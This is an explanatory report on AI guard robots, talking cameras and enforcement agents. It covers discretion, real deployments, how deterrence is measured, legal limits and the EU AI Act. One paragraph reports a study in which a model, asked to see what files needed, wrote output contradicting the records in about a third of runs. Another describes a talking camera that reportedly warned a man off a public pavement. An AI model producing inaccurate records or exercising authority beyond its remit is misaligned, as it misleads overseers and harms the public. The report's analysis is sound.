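# AI Guards and Enforcement Agents: How Machines Should Use Discretion with the Public

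## Discretion and the machines that now exercise it

AI guards and enforcement agents are machines that watch places where the public goes and act on what they detect about the people there. They include patrol robots in railway stations, cameras with loudspeakers, robot traffic officers, weapon detectors in schools and systems that issue fines. Some only send pictures to staff, while others speak to people, shut them out, call the police or fine them. Guards, inspectors and police officers have long done the same work, and much of it is choosing a response when the rules allow several. Lawyers and scholars of public administration call this freedom to choose "discretion".

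A man is sitting on the floor of a railway station after closing time. A guard asks him to leave, and he does not answer. He may be drunk, ill or deaf, or he may be waiting for a friend and listening to music on headphones. From ten metres away, these cases can look the same.

Leaving him alone for a while suits a man who is waiting, but it could kill a man who is having a stroke. Asking again, louder, takes only a few seconds, but a deaf man still won't hear, and a guard who takes silence for defiance will now treat him as a troublemaker. The guard could instead crouch where he can see a face and a gesture, at some risk if he is drunk and lashes out. Ordering him to leave makes the waiting man miss his meeting, and sends the drunk man towards the road and the ill man away from help. Calling an ambulance is right for illness and sensible for dangerous drunkenness, but in the other two cases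 it ties up a crew that somebody else may need. Calling the police brings people who can use force to a man who may be unable to hear or obey them. Fining him for trespass helps nobody that night, and it punishes the ill man for being ill. Lifting him by the arms may injure him or start a fight.

No single response is cheapest in all four cases, and the guard has to pick one before knowing which case it is.

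### What discretion is

The standard definition of discretion comes from *Discretionary Justice* (1969) by Kenneth Culp Davis, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Davis wrote that an officer has discretion whenever the effective limits on the officer's power leave that person "free to make a choice among possible courses of action or inaction". By this definition, a guard who walks past a man lying on the floor has exercised discretion too. Effective limits are the limits on what the officer can do in practice, whatever the rulebook says. For a robot, they are set by its hardware, its software permissions and the people who supervise it. Anyone who specifies such a machine needs a slightly narrower definition, in which discretion is the freedom to choose among several permitted responses, including doing nothing, and any other response is a fault.

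Pepinsky (1984), in *Better Living Through Police Discretion*, called Davis's definition clear, simple and implausible. His evidence was a study of patrol officers who were sure that they could use their own judgment about whether to file a crime report. When the dispatcher had named an offence and the complainant confirmed that some offence had taken place, the officers filed a report 90% of the time. When the dispatcher had named no offence, they filed only four reports in more than 200 calls. Pepinsky concluded that discretion is the variation in decisions that an observer cannot explain. This definition is too broad, since it would count the random errors of a faulty sensor as discretion, but looking for unexplained variation is a sound method that also works for machines. If a robot's specification allows it to help, warn or wait, but its logs show a warning in 99% of encounters, the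 robot has very little discretion in practice.

Davis worried about injustice to individuals. "The power to be lenient is the power to discriminate", he wrote, and a guard who lets one sleeper stay and moves on another may be discriminating. When a system applies different standards to cases that are alike in the relevant facts, this is called norm inconsistency. Davis wanted to abolish unnecessary discretion and discipline the rest, with rules to confine it, openness to structure it, and supervision and review to check it. Reiss (1970), in *Culp: Discretionary Justice*, a review of the book, found the proposals reasonable but poorly supported, because Davis gave no way to find the optimum degree of control he sought and no before-and-after evidence that his remedies reduced injustice. Reiss also suspected that rules create some openings for arbitrary treatment even as they close others.

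Pepinsky raised the further difficulty that holding people to account makes sense only if they could have acted otherwise. An officer on the platform who has no choice is answering for a superior's decision, so the person to question is whoever made the rule.

### From the officer to the designer

The political scientist Michael Lipsky called the people who make such choices in public service "street-level bureaucrats", first in a 1969 working paper and then at length in a 1980 book. The term covers public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or sanctions, such as police officers, teachers and welfare workers. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) gives the example of officers who never ticket drivers slightly over the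 speed limit, which makes the real limit higher than the one on the sign. Many station guards work for private contractors and so fall outside Lipsky's definition, but they too decide how to apply written rules to people.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed this arrangement in the Netherlands. Officials who awarded student grants once judged each applicant personally. They gave a young woman less because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officials were mostly pressing a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, the computer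 made the decision alone, and a human looked at the case only if the student objected. Traffic policing changed similarly. A patrol officer could once stop a speeding driver and give only a warning, but from 1990 cameras and a central collection agency replaced that choice with a fixed fine.

The official at the window could no longer act on a prejudice about cars. But the people who turned the law into software still had discretion, because they had to choose definitions and give vague terms an exact meaning. The designers of the grant system built in their own reading of the travel-expense rules, which an administrative court rejected. Someone must make many similar choices for a guard robot, such as how many minutes of sitting count as loitering and whether silence counts as refusal. A bad threshold affects more people than a human guard's bad guess, because the robot applies it to everyone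 who sits down.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and left open whether policing would follow. They expected automation to be easy where the law has an if/then form and difficult where it lists interests for an official to weigh. By that test, "nobody on the platforms after midnight" would be easier to automate than "keep passengers safe". In a later update, *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) reported that computers decided some 90% of the 11 million Dutch tax returns filed each year, and said the discretion lay with programmers and data analysts. They still made no general claim about the police. They also cited Dutch research which found that some freedom of choice persists at the operational level, where the technology hides it.

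### Language models and the unforeseen case

Fixed programs handle unforeseen cases badly. Alkhatib and Bernstein attributed this to timing. An official who meets an unusual case can reconsider the rule's purpose before deciding, but the algorithms they studied applied a boundary drawn in advance and were corrected only after the decision, if at all. For example, Facebook's human moderators had to work out what counted as breastfeeding as unusual cases arrived, while its later nudity detector simply removed several of the same kinds of photograph.

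That account predates agents built on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can read instructions, write out reasoning and operate other software. Such an agent can write out an argument about the man on the floor before it chooses a response. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, therefore see a break with the Dutch story. They argue that earlier automation moved discretion into the design of the system, whereas language-model agents exercise it themselves, without a caseworker's professional norms, accountability or local knowledge.

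The experiment gave ten models the working files of four imaginary public services, among them a hospital planning its wards and a city allocating a budget. The files contained work that needed doing, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the records. Under open prompts like "Do what you want", the models read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When the prompt asked for a summary of the files, the models produced something in 86.0% of runs, but they had read the substantive records in only half of those. A vaguer instruction to look at the files and see what needed doing changed little for most models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which worked on a pending problem in 87% of those runs and wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35%.

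These were small models or models from 2025, well behind the best of late 2026, and they handled office files with no member of the public present, so the percentages are of little use in predicting behavior in a station. The differences between models are more worrying for an operator. Under the same open prompts, one model produced output in 0% of runs and another in 90%, though much of the latter was boilerplate, and the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. An operator who replaces the model inside a guard robot but keeps the same instructions may unintentionally change the guard's policy.

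There is less evidence on how good such judgments are. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested unadapted language models on deciding which homeless people should get help first. The models' decisions matched neither the official points system nor the judgment of experienced caseworkers.

A model's leanings come partly from its training, in which people or other programs compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the latitude these judges have "alignment discretion". They measured it in two safety datasets and found that annotators often used it arbitrarily. Models trained on the data also developed their own ways of ranking conflicting principles. A trained preference repeats at once across millions of conversations, whereas a court's errors spread case by case and other courts can correct them. In the case of the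 man on the floor, courtesy, keeping the station clear and concern for his health conflict, and the way a model weighs them may come partly from annotators who never had a station in mind.

### Seven levels of authority

How much this matters depends on which of seven powers the machine has. An operator can grant or withhold each one separately.

| Level | What the machine may do | With the man on the floor |
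|---|---|---|
| Observe | Record and report to staff | Send video of him to the control room |
| Help | Offer information or assistance that a person can refuse | Ask whether he needs a doctor |
| Warn | Tell a person that conduct breaks a rule | Say that the station has closed |
| Exclude | Refuse entry or order a person out | Order him to leave |
| Summon | Send for police, paramedics or guards | Call an ambulance |
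| Penalise | Impose a fine, debt or similar sanction | Fine him for trespass |
| Use physical force | Push, hold or block a person | Drag him to the exit |

Machines at the first two levels are already common. Российская газета's *За порядком в Покровском-Стрешневе теперь присматривает робособака* (2026) describes a robot dog on trial in Moscow's Pokrovskoye-Streshnevo district that relays everything it films to a specialist's monitor or augmented-reality glasses. Euronews (2026) described robot dogs patrolling metro platforms in the Chinese city of Hefei while humanoid robots gave passengers directions. A wheeled robot guide dog helped 87 visually impaired passengers at one Shenzhen station, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Metro to expand AI robotic guide dog service* (2026). Many machines combine levels. The humanoid at Visakhapatnam station in India uses face recognition to detect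 intruders and makes announcements in three languages, according to Rediff's *What's This Robot Doing At Vizag Station?* (2026).

At the warning level, *视频｜“智”斗黑车，长沙火车南站机器人“上岗”* (胡 and 侯, 2026) describes a police robot that moves through the exit hall of Changsha South station and repeats a notice against unlicensed taxis. CRI Hindi's *छांगशा* (2026) reports that a patrol robot was still on duty there on 24 November. The taxi notice is for everyone in the hall, whereas a talk-down is a spoken warning from a camera or robot to a person it has detected, worded by software or a remote operator. Hangzhou's traffic robots give talk-downs to cyclists without helmets but cannot arrest anyone (AsiaOne, *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*, 2026), and a human decides what to do about the offences they record (Popa, *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except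 stop you*, 2026).

Ticket gates and the Dutch speeding system are clearer examples of the stronger powers than any robot. An ordinary ticket gate excludes people with no discretion at all, and the speeding system penalises them. The Changsha robot comes close to summoning the police, since it has risk alerts and a one-button alarm linked to them, though a person presumably has to press the button. None of these patrol robots is reported to have the power to use force, and Popa notes that Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers and not to equipment.

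The table's order is only a rough guide to harm. Calling an ambulance usually does less harm than ordering a sick man into the street. Calling armed police can be the most dangerous act in the table, and it gives an unarmed machine a part in any force the police use.

### A station robot and its 2,000 encounters

A hypothetical wheeled guard robot works at a railway station. It has cameras, a speaker, a language model that interprets scenes and composes its speech, and a link to a control room, where staff monitor its reports and can speak through it, overrule it or send help. It has no arms, but it is heavy enough to block a doorway. Each month it flags 2,000 encounters, about 67 a day, in which a person or event may need a response, including the one with the man on the floor.

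Most of the month's 2,000 encounters will be harmless. This matters because how far anyone should trust an alert depends partly on the base rate, which is how common an event is among all the cases the machine examines. A false alarm is an alert about a threat or offence that did not exist. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, for example, an AI detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Suppose that four of the encounters involve a weapon, and that the robot's detector catches all four but wrongly alerts on 1% of the other 1,996. The control room would receive about 24 weapon alerts, and about 20 of them would be false. If 200 encounters involved weapons, the same detector would raise 200 real alerts and 18 false ones. An alert is therefore much more likely to be false where weapons are rare, even though the detector is equally good in both cases. Making the detector less sensitive would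 reduce false alarms but raise the chance of missing a real weapon.

De-escalation means using time, distance and speech to calm a confrontation so that nobody needs to use force. The robot might stop several metres from the man, speak quietly and wait. It has an advantage over a human guard here, since nobody gets hurt if he kicks it.

Handover means passing a decision or an encounter from the machine to a human. An operator who studies the video and calls an ambulance takes over the decision while the robot stays with the man, whereas a guard who comes down and kneels beside him takes over the encounter. If an operator spent three minutes on every flagged encounter, this one robot would take up a little over three hours a day. Ten robots would take up more than thirty hours a day, so the operator would need a way to choose which encounters to leave to the machines.

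## What deployed guard robots and talking cameras have achieved

Companies and cities have been putting guard robots in public places for about ten years, and many have stopped using them. In 2026 the news outlet Proof News searched press reports, contacted contract holders and found at least 21 security robot deployments in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company that makes a person-sized wheeled robot called the K5, had more contracts than any other maker and most of the cancellations.

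Buyers should not read 13 out of 21 as a failure rate, because Proof News probably missed many deployments. IPVM, a trade publication on surveillance equipment, quotes a filing in which Knightscope alone reported 23 customers and 52 machines in mid-2020. The missed deployments may well be ones that drew little public attention. BriefGlance's *Knightscope Secures $2M in Contracts, Expanding Autonomous Security Footprint* lists a health system that has renewed for a ninth consecutive year and an entertainment company in its eighth. Cities usually have to explain in public why they keep or drop a robot, but hospitals and casinos seldom do.

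The reasons for keeping or dropping a robot also differ, because a robot can do well on one of three measures (deterrence, detection and quality of treatment) and badly on another. Deterrence means that people refrain from an offence because the robot is there. Detection means that the robot registers an offence or an emergency and staff learn of it in time to act. Quality of treatment is how people fare when the robot deals with them, including the many who have done nothing wrong. A robot that frightened everybody out of a car park would do very well on deterrence but badly on quality of treatment.

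### How four deployments ended

Dublin, a city near Columbus, Ohio, rented two Knightscope robots for $128,080 a year. The deputy police chief expected them to help the department make the most of its resources, WHIO reported. One robot, intended for a riverside park, never went into service. The other patrolled a parking garage from 25 July 2025 until the city ended the programme on 12 May 2026, according to Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*. In nearly ten months it identified no crimes and contributed to no tickets or arrests. The city said the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs" and expected a refund that would reduce the bill to $67,548, or about $232 for each day of patrol.

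The zero is weak evidence about how well the robot detects crime. A garage with almost no crime would produce a zero whether or not the robot could detect offences, and so would a garage where the robot deterred every thief. To tell these cases apart, Dublin would need to know how many offences in the garage were discovered by other means during the same months.

The robot's job at San Antonio's airport barely involved the public. Staff regularly set off door alarms in secure areas, and federal rules require a response. The robot was supposed to go to the door so that someone in the command centre could look at the person's badge. San Antonio Report wrote that the city council approved the contract by seven votes to three, at $21,000 a year with an option to leave after 30 days. The airport ended the contract after a one-month test in 2024. Its spokesperson said that the robot had trouble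 with badge scanning, communication and navigation, and did not respond efficiently to alarms. Knightscope (2024) had announced the airport as a new deployment, so a vendor's customer list can include month-long trials.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI cannot handle the ambiguous situations that guards and police face every day. She said such systems do well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" outside their training data, and she does not expect this to change soon. Language models have improved a great deal since most of these robots were deployed, so the robots' past failures are poor evidence of how well a current model would interpret an ambiguous scene. But San Antonio's robot failed even at a narrow task, and although a newer model might be able to read the badge, the robot would still have to reach the door.

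New York's police put a K5 in the Times Square subway station in October 2023. Mayor Eric Adams called it a good investment at $9 an hour. Sommerfeldt's *NYPD 'robocop' no longer patrolling following end of pilot program* reports that two officers had to accompany the robot at all times, apparently to stop people from vandalising it. 404 Media cites federal statistics that put a private guard's pay at about $40,000 a year, roughly half of a police officer's. At those rates, and with a 2,080-hour working year, the two officers would cost about $77 an hour in wages, more than eight times the robot's hourly price.

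Adams had promised that the robot's escort would end with the pilot, but the patrols stopped after two months, and the robot was kept in a storage room while the six-month contract continued. City leaders did not answer when Proof News asked why they had not renewed the contract. Shane Ferro, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, said the police could never explain what the robot did that the cameras in Times Square were not already doing.

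IDEA Tempe, a mixed-use campus in Tempe, Arizona, had three Dax robots from the Oregon company Daxbot, each about three feet tall with cartoon eyes. By March 2026 they were gone, for unknown reasons. Neither the campus nor Daxbot answered questions about the contract. Some months earlier, Adam Pioth, a local man who often visited the robots, had noticed that they no longer shouted that he was trespassing. Instead they stopped, looked at him and rolled slowly on. Somebody had presumably turned off the warnings.

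### Salem and the problem of measuring deterrence

Salem, Oregon, also rented Daxbots to deter trespassing, reckless driving and parties in a downtown parking garage. According to the City of Salem's *Security Robot to Launch at Pringle Parkade* (2026), speed bumps and other changes to the building had solved only part of the problem. Fixed cameras would cost about $187,000 and, in the city's view, would record bad behaviour without deterring it. The robots cost $12 an hour for a 15-hour patrol each day, about a third of the price of a contracted guard. At that rate, $187,000 would pay for nearly three years of patrols, although the city would still need guards to respond when a robot found something.

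Two robots patrolled at a time. When one detected a person, Daxbot staff in another town watched the live video and decided whether to call the city's security contractor or the police. They had made no such calls when Salem Reporter published *City tests security robots in Salem parking garage* early in the trial. A Daxbot salesperson told the paper that the aim was fewer calls, because the robot's physical presence would keep trouble away. In Dublin, an absence of incidents had counted against the robot.

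The pilot ended in April 2026, and the city said it had no further funding for robot security. A police sergeant later told Proof News that complaints about the garage had fallen drastically since the robots left. He could not say whether the cause was new traffic-calming devices or a lingering effect of the patrols. Nobody can separate the two effects without a similar garage that got the devices but no robots.

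Vendors make bolder claims. When seven clients renewed, Knightscope (2023) said that its products had enabled them to reduce crime rates. A client that renews presumably thinks the service is worth its price, but it may not have compared its crime figures with anyone else's. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, accepts that visible cameras on a robot can sometimes deter crime without the expense of a guard's salary. But he told Proof News that it is unclear whether robots prevent or solve crimes better than people, and he called them "security theater". The evidence from Salem is consistent with both Ferguson's view and Daxbot's.

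### Hangzhou's traffic robots

The most detailed figures on deterrence come from Hangzhou, in eastern China. Fifteen robots made by the local firm SUPCON Information have worked at road junctions there since 1 May 2026. They look for e-bike riders without helmets or with passengers, vehicles stopped over the stop line, and pedestrians crossing against the signal. If a person ignores three reminders, the system sends a file to a police centre, according to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026).

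SUPCON, which sells the robots, said that by August they had issued more than 170,000 warnings and had helped to cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40%. It also said they recognised violations with more than 95% accuracy. Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried, could not verify these figures, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not respond to its request for comment.

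In June, Chen Sanchuan, deputy head of a police traffic squadron, told People's Daily that the robots take over routine work and leave officers free for accidents and emergencies. The robots could free up officers even if they changed nobody's behaviour. SUPCON's Cao Hui also wants them to remind people before bad riding becomes a habit, instead of punishing them afterwards. For the rider, this is a milder form of enforcement than a camera that sends a fine.

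The number of warnings measures only how busy the robots were, and it is hard to interpret. In late June People's Daily reported more than 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours of service. Divided among 15 robots over eight weeks, those hours come to about 46 minutes per robot per day, yet Cao said that the robots operate from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. To reach 170,000 warnings by 20 August, they would have had to issue them at nearly six times their earlier daily rate. Perhaps they spent far longer on the street in summer, or the company changed how it counted. If the robots count the offences, the monthly totals depend on how long they were out, where they stood and how their software was set. A 40% fall means little until SUPCON says who counted the offences and how many riders went past.

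The 95% accuracy figure is also incomplete, because it could mean two things. Suppose that 1,000 riders pass a robot and 100 of them have no helmet. If the robot is right about 95% of the riders in each group, it correctly warns 95 riders without helmets and wrongly warns 45 who are wearing them, so nearly a third of its warnings are wrong. If the figure means that 95% of the warnings are correct, about 8,500 of the 170,000 warnings were mistakes. A buyer should ask which of these the vendor measured, and in what weather, since Cao acknowledged that strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the sensors.

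It would not be difficult for police to run a controlled comparison by choosing 30 similar junctions and drawing lots for the 15 that get a robot. Fixed cameras or human observers, the same at all 30, would count offences per 1,000 riders for some weeks before and after the robots arrived. Drawing lots matters because police tend to send new equipment to the worst junctions, and a junction that has just had an unusually bad month tends to improve anyway. Comparing with the other 15 junctions would help separate the robots' effect from that of weather, holidays and helmet campaigns. This matters in Hangzhou because the robots started work there during the crowded Labour Day holiday.

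Suppose that offences fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 riders at junctions with robots, and from 100 to 75 at junctions without them. The raw fall would be 40%, but 25 of those 40 offences would have disappeared without any robot. Compared with the 75 offences expected without them, the robots would have cut offences by 20%. Observers could keep counting after the robots left, to find out whether riders had formed the habit Cao hopes for. Some junctions could also get a plain loudspeaker playing the same reminders, to test whether the robot's physical presence adds anything to its voice.

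Companies are deploying robots before any such test has been done. SUPCON said in August that nearly 50 of its robots were working in about eight cities, and it expected almost 200 by the end of the year. Another Hangzhou company, DEEP Robotics, tried its two-legged DR02 humanoid at busy junctions and in a wetland park in early October. InternetUA's *Помічники поліції* (2026) called the trial an experiment and reported that the robots used speech and gestures to remind cyclists and pedestrians of the rules but issued no fines.

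On 1 November, a version of the same robot joined the patrols around a sports centre at the Hangzhou Marathon, which had 36,000 runners. According to *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026), the company said the robot could cover blind spots left by fixed cameras and reduce officers' workload. The company gave no figures on whether anyone crossed the road more safely.

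### Talking cameras and displacement

A camera with a loudspeaker can give a talk-down just as a robot can. LiveView Technologies, an American company, makes mobile units with floodlights, strobe lights, speakers and three cameras on a 22-foot mast. In Government Technology's *Talking Agentic AI Cameras*, the company presents new software that interprets the scene, decides whether to involve a human and can compose the spoken warning itself. A demonstration video shows two people with a blanket approaching a parking garage. A voice describes their clothes and tells them to leave, and they walk away.

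Steve Lindsey, a co-founder, said the company was seeing "immediate benefits" against illegal dumping, vagrancy, drug dealing and prostitution, and that officers could spend their time on matters that need a human. He gave no crime figures. The video shows two people leaving after a talk-down, but it doesn't show what they had come to do or where they went next.

Criminologists call it displacement when an offence moves to another place or time instead of ceasing. Suppose a talking camera cuts illegal dumping at one lot from 20 loads a month to 8, while dumping at the neighbouring lots rises from 10 loads to 19. The owner of the first lot sees a fall of 60% and renews the contract, but the city, which has to clear up all the lots, sees a fall only from 30 loads to 27. Dumping may also fall at the neighbouring lots if people don't know how far the camera can see. A study therefore has to count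 offences in the surrounding streets and in a similar area too far away for the camera to affect. A fall in vagrancy at one site is an especially doubtful success, because a homeless person who leaves one doorway still has to sleep somewhere.

Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubted that somebody who ignores a camera would care about "a robot voice yelling". An operator could test this by leaving the cameras and lights on every night and turning on the voice only on randomly chosen nights. Maass was more worried about software that acts on its own guesses about what people are doing. A fall in crime would not address that concern, since the software could also be driving away people who had a right to be there.

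### How the machines have treated people

In 2017, the San Francisco SPCA, an animal shelter, used a Knightscope robot to patrol its premises. A widely shared report said the robot was there to "deter" nearby homeless encampments. The shelter received hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism against it and gave up the robot (Morris, 2017, *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry*). It promised a more consensual, local approach to any future use. The critics objected to the robot's reported purpose, so they would have had more to object to if it had cleared the pavement perfectly.

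Guard robots may also keep away people they were never meant to deter. Montgomery County, Maryland, planned a one-year trial of a robot in a busy parking garage in Silver Spring, which has a large immigrant population. County officials said the robot would not use facial recognition or record sound. Residents and council leaders still feared that it would make people feel watched or unwelcome, and the county dropped the plan before the robot's official launch. FOX 5 DC's *Montgomery County ends security robot pilot program amid community concerns about surveillance* quotes a spokesperson who cited "heightened apprehension towards the government", especially among minority residents. The county never learned how many people would have avoided the garage, and counting car break-ins during a trial would not have measured that.

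Some of the direct encounters have gone poorly. The Star's *Two robots are patrolling downtown parking garages in the US* (2024) reports that robots in two Denver garages count down from five when a person lingers too long, then call human guards. The ill man on the station floor would have had five seconds to move before the robot called a guard. In Tempe, two Dax robots told three young men that they were trespassing, and the men seemed ready to kick them. Phoenix New Times' *Uncanny Valley* describes how Pioth, the regular visitor, calmed the men down, which the robots could not do. The police later questioned Pioth because someone had accused him of trespassing and damaging the robots. He denied damaging them, but the police told him not to return.

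Other people like the machines. A K5 has patrolled Park Central, a commercial development in Phoenix, since 2021, and an executive of the company that owns it told Phoenix New Times that people love the robot and take selfies with it. Visitors to the Salem garage also posed with the robots there. This popularity has some value to an owner, but it comes mostly from people the robot has not told to leave.

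A robot's form and the time of day seem to affect whether it makes passers-by feel safer. In *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 25 people pairs of computer-generated images of Seoul streets and asked which street looked safer. Participants had read that a humanoid robot was there to patrol for security and assist pedestrians, but they chose the street with the humanoid over the same street without a robot in only 28% of trials (19% by day and 37% at night). The figure for a small delivery robot was 59%. The sample was tiny and nobody met a moving robot, but the result gives little support to the idea that a visible robot guard reassures the public.

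Jang and colleagues also gave the task to two AI models, which answered as imaginary Korean residents. One, Gemma, chose the humanoid at night in 65% of trials, compared with 37% for the real people. A city that surveyed simulated residents before buying a robot could badly overestimate how welcome it would be to real ones.

### What vendors and governments plan next

Several vendors are moving away from robots that guard alone. Knightscope bought a national guard company in 2026, and its chief executive, William Santana Li, told Proof News that neither technology nor people can do everything but that the combination "can be very powerful". Knightscope now markets a service in which a human supervisor assesses risks and decides when to escalate, and licensed guards respond on the spot. The robots' human competitors had long said something similar. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a guard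 firm near Columbus, told Proof News that calming a tense situation takes a human touch. Daxbot has found work that involves fewer tense situations, with at least nine American cities hiring its robots to check whether pavements meet disability standards.

Singapore has tried using robots to police minor misconduct and is now investing heavily in other work for them. In September 2021 it tested two patrol robots called Xavier in the Toa Payoh district, where they looked for smoking in prohibited places, illegal hawking and gatherings larger than the pandemic rules allowed. A newer patrol robot, GIBSON, began trials with the airport police in July 2025, according to *2025 a year of game changers and big wins* by HTX, the government agency that develops technology for the police, prisons and civil defence.

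On 30 September 2026 the agency opened a centre for humanoid robots, to which the government has committed S$100 million. *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028* (Sun, 2026) lists the possible tasks: handling hazardous materials, examining the scene after an explosion, searching prison cells and restocking ambulances. None of these tasks requires a robot to decide whether a member of the public should move on. Edwin Tong, a government minister, said that the robots would do routine, physically demanding or dangerous work, while officers would keep work that calls for empathy, judgment and leadership. The target is to have the robots working beside officers by 2028. In May 2025 the government had hoped for mid-2027, according to *Singapore's Home Team humanoid robots to be deployed by mid-2027* (The Star, 2025).

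## Setting the limits of the machine's authority

Singapore plans to leave work that calls for judgment to its officers. An operator whose robot will deal with the public has to be more exact and decide, for each of the seven levels of authority, whether the machine may act alone, needs a human's approval or may not act at all. The natural starting point is what a human in the same post may lawfully do, since a robot that replaces a guard should not have more power than the guard had. The operator can then remove any powers that the law reserves for people, and any where a mistake by the machine would do too much harm.

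### What guards and police officers may do

Most of a private guard's authority comes from the property owner. In the United States and England, an owner can usually withdraw permission to be on the premises, within the limits of discrimination law and of any contract, such as a passenger's ticket. Anyone who stays after that is a trespasser. An English guard may then use reasonable force to remove them but usually cannot arrest them, because simple trespass is a civil wrong. In most American states, refusing to leave is a crime, so the guard can call the police, who can make an arrest. English contract guards need a licence from a public regulator, the Security Industry Authority, but the licence gives them no more power to arrest or search than any other citizen has.

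Anyone in England may arrest a person whom they reasonably suspect of committing an indictable offence, meaning one that can go before a jury. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 sets conditions, including that a police officer cannot practicably make the arrest instead. If the suspected offence is already over, the arrest is lawful only if somebody did commit it. In *R v Self* (1992), a jury acquitted a man of stealing a bar of chocolate, and the Court of Appeal held that the people who had tried to arrest him therefore had no power to do so. A police officer's arrest is lawful even if there was no offence, provided the officer had reasonable grounds to suspect one and to think the arrest necessary.

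American rules vary by state. Most states have a "shopkeeper's privilege", which lets a shop hold a suspected thief for a reasonable time and in a reasonable manner. California also lets a private person make an arrest for an offence committed in their presence. Georgia abolished most of its citizen's arrest law in 2021, after a prosecutor had cited it to excuse the men who chased and killed Ahmaud Arbery, a Black jogger. Police officers can briefly stop a person on reasonable suspicion of a crime and make an arrest on probable cause, a higher standard.

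These powers to detain belong to people, and a machine cannot take them over, because they depend on what a particular person suspected and whether that person had good grounds. A guard may treat a robot's alert as one ground, but must still judge how reliable it is. Most of the station robot's weapon alerts would be false, so an alert alone would be a poor reason to physically restrain anyone.

The owner's right to exclude is easier to pass to a machine, since owners already exercise it through signs and locked doors. But the wording of a rule can still require a human. England's Railway Byelaws make it an offence to loiter after "an authorised person" has asked you to leave. A robot probably doesn't count as one, so an employee in the control room should speak the order through the robot's loudspeaker. Another byelaw forbids people to remain where a notice prohibits access, so a sign saying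 that the station is closed may do more to establish that offence than anything the robot says.

The station robot could also detain people by accident, because it is heavy enough to block a doorway. In *Bird v Jones* (1845), an English court held that blocking a man's way in one direction did not imprison him, since he could still turn back. But if a robot blocks the only exit, its owner could face a claim for false imprisonment.

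### The pharmacy camera in Seattle

People can hear a loudspeaker beyond the edge of a property, where the owner's authority stops. FOX 13 Seattle's *Neighbor calls new talking security camera outside Queen Anne CVS 'intrusive'* reports that a camera above the pavement outside a pharmacy played a recorded warning that the area was under surveillance and that "loitering is prohibited here". Wesley Keller, who lives nearby, said he was waiting for a bus early one morning when a voice from the camera described his jeans and backpack and threatened to call the police if he did not get on the next bus.

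CVS, the pharmacy chain, denied that the system could do this. It said that the cameras covered only the entrances and immediate premises, and that the system periodically played a recorded message. The two accounts conflict, and the report does not establish which is right. Even if CVS is right, the recording is a problem, because the word "here" in the message means wherever the listener is standing. Keller said he was on a city pavement, where CVS had no right to tell him to move.

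The police have limited power to clear a pavement. In *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that told officers to disperse loitering groups if they suspected that one member belonged to a gang. It defined loitering as remaining in one place "with no apparent purpose", which gave officers too much discretion. A camera that judges whether a man has a good reason to stand at a bus stop would be using discretion that the court denied the police.

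An operator can prevent much of this when installing the speaker. In the open air, sound falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so a message at 70 decibels two metres from the speaker is still about 58 decibels at eight metres, close to the level of ordinary conversation. Someone should listen from the pavement at the quietest hour. The message should also name the place it covers, for example "this doorway", and the software should ignore anyone outside the boundary.

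Keller complained to the city, which said it would forward his report to the police. The police told FOX 13 that they needed more information. If the camera had carried a notice with the operator's name and telephone number, Keller could have contacted the operator first.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems according to their purpose. It bans some uses, including most live facial recognition by police in public places, and imposes heavy duties on others it classes as high-risk. High-risk uses in law enforcement include assessing whether a person will offend, judging the reliability of evidence and profiling people during an investigation. The Act's definition of law enforcement covers activities by the authorities "or on their behalf". According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that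 phrase includes private firms to which an authority outsources its work. A shopping centre that runs a robot for its own purposes would normally fall outside the law-enforcement category.

Most of what a guard robot does falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category for law enforcement, even when the police use it. The Commission's draft examples, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, exclude systems that detect weapons, gunshots, riders without helmets, or unusual behaviour such as running or a fighting stance. By these examples, Hangzhou's traffic robots would not be high-risk under this category if they worked in Europe. Face recognition could still make them high-risk, because the Act has a separate category for biometrics.

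Calling for help is a less certain case. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI that dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, or prioritizes calls for them. A robot that calls an ambulance is probably more like a bystander, because a dispatcher still decides what to send. A robot that could dispatch the crew itself would be much closer to the listed use.

Under the European Commission's draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. It can, however, help to show that the machine performs only a narrow or preparatory task. A supplier also cannot avoid the duties by splitting a system into parts. If one program matches faces and another tells the robot whom to exclude, the draft treats them as a single system.

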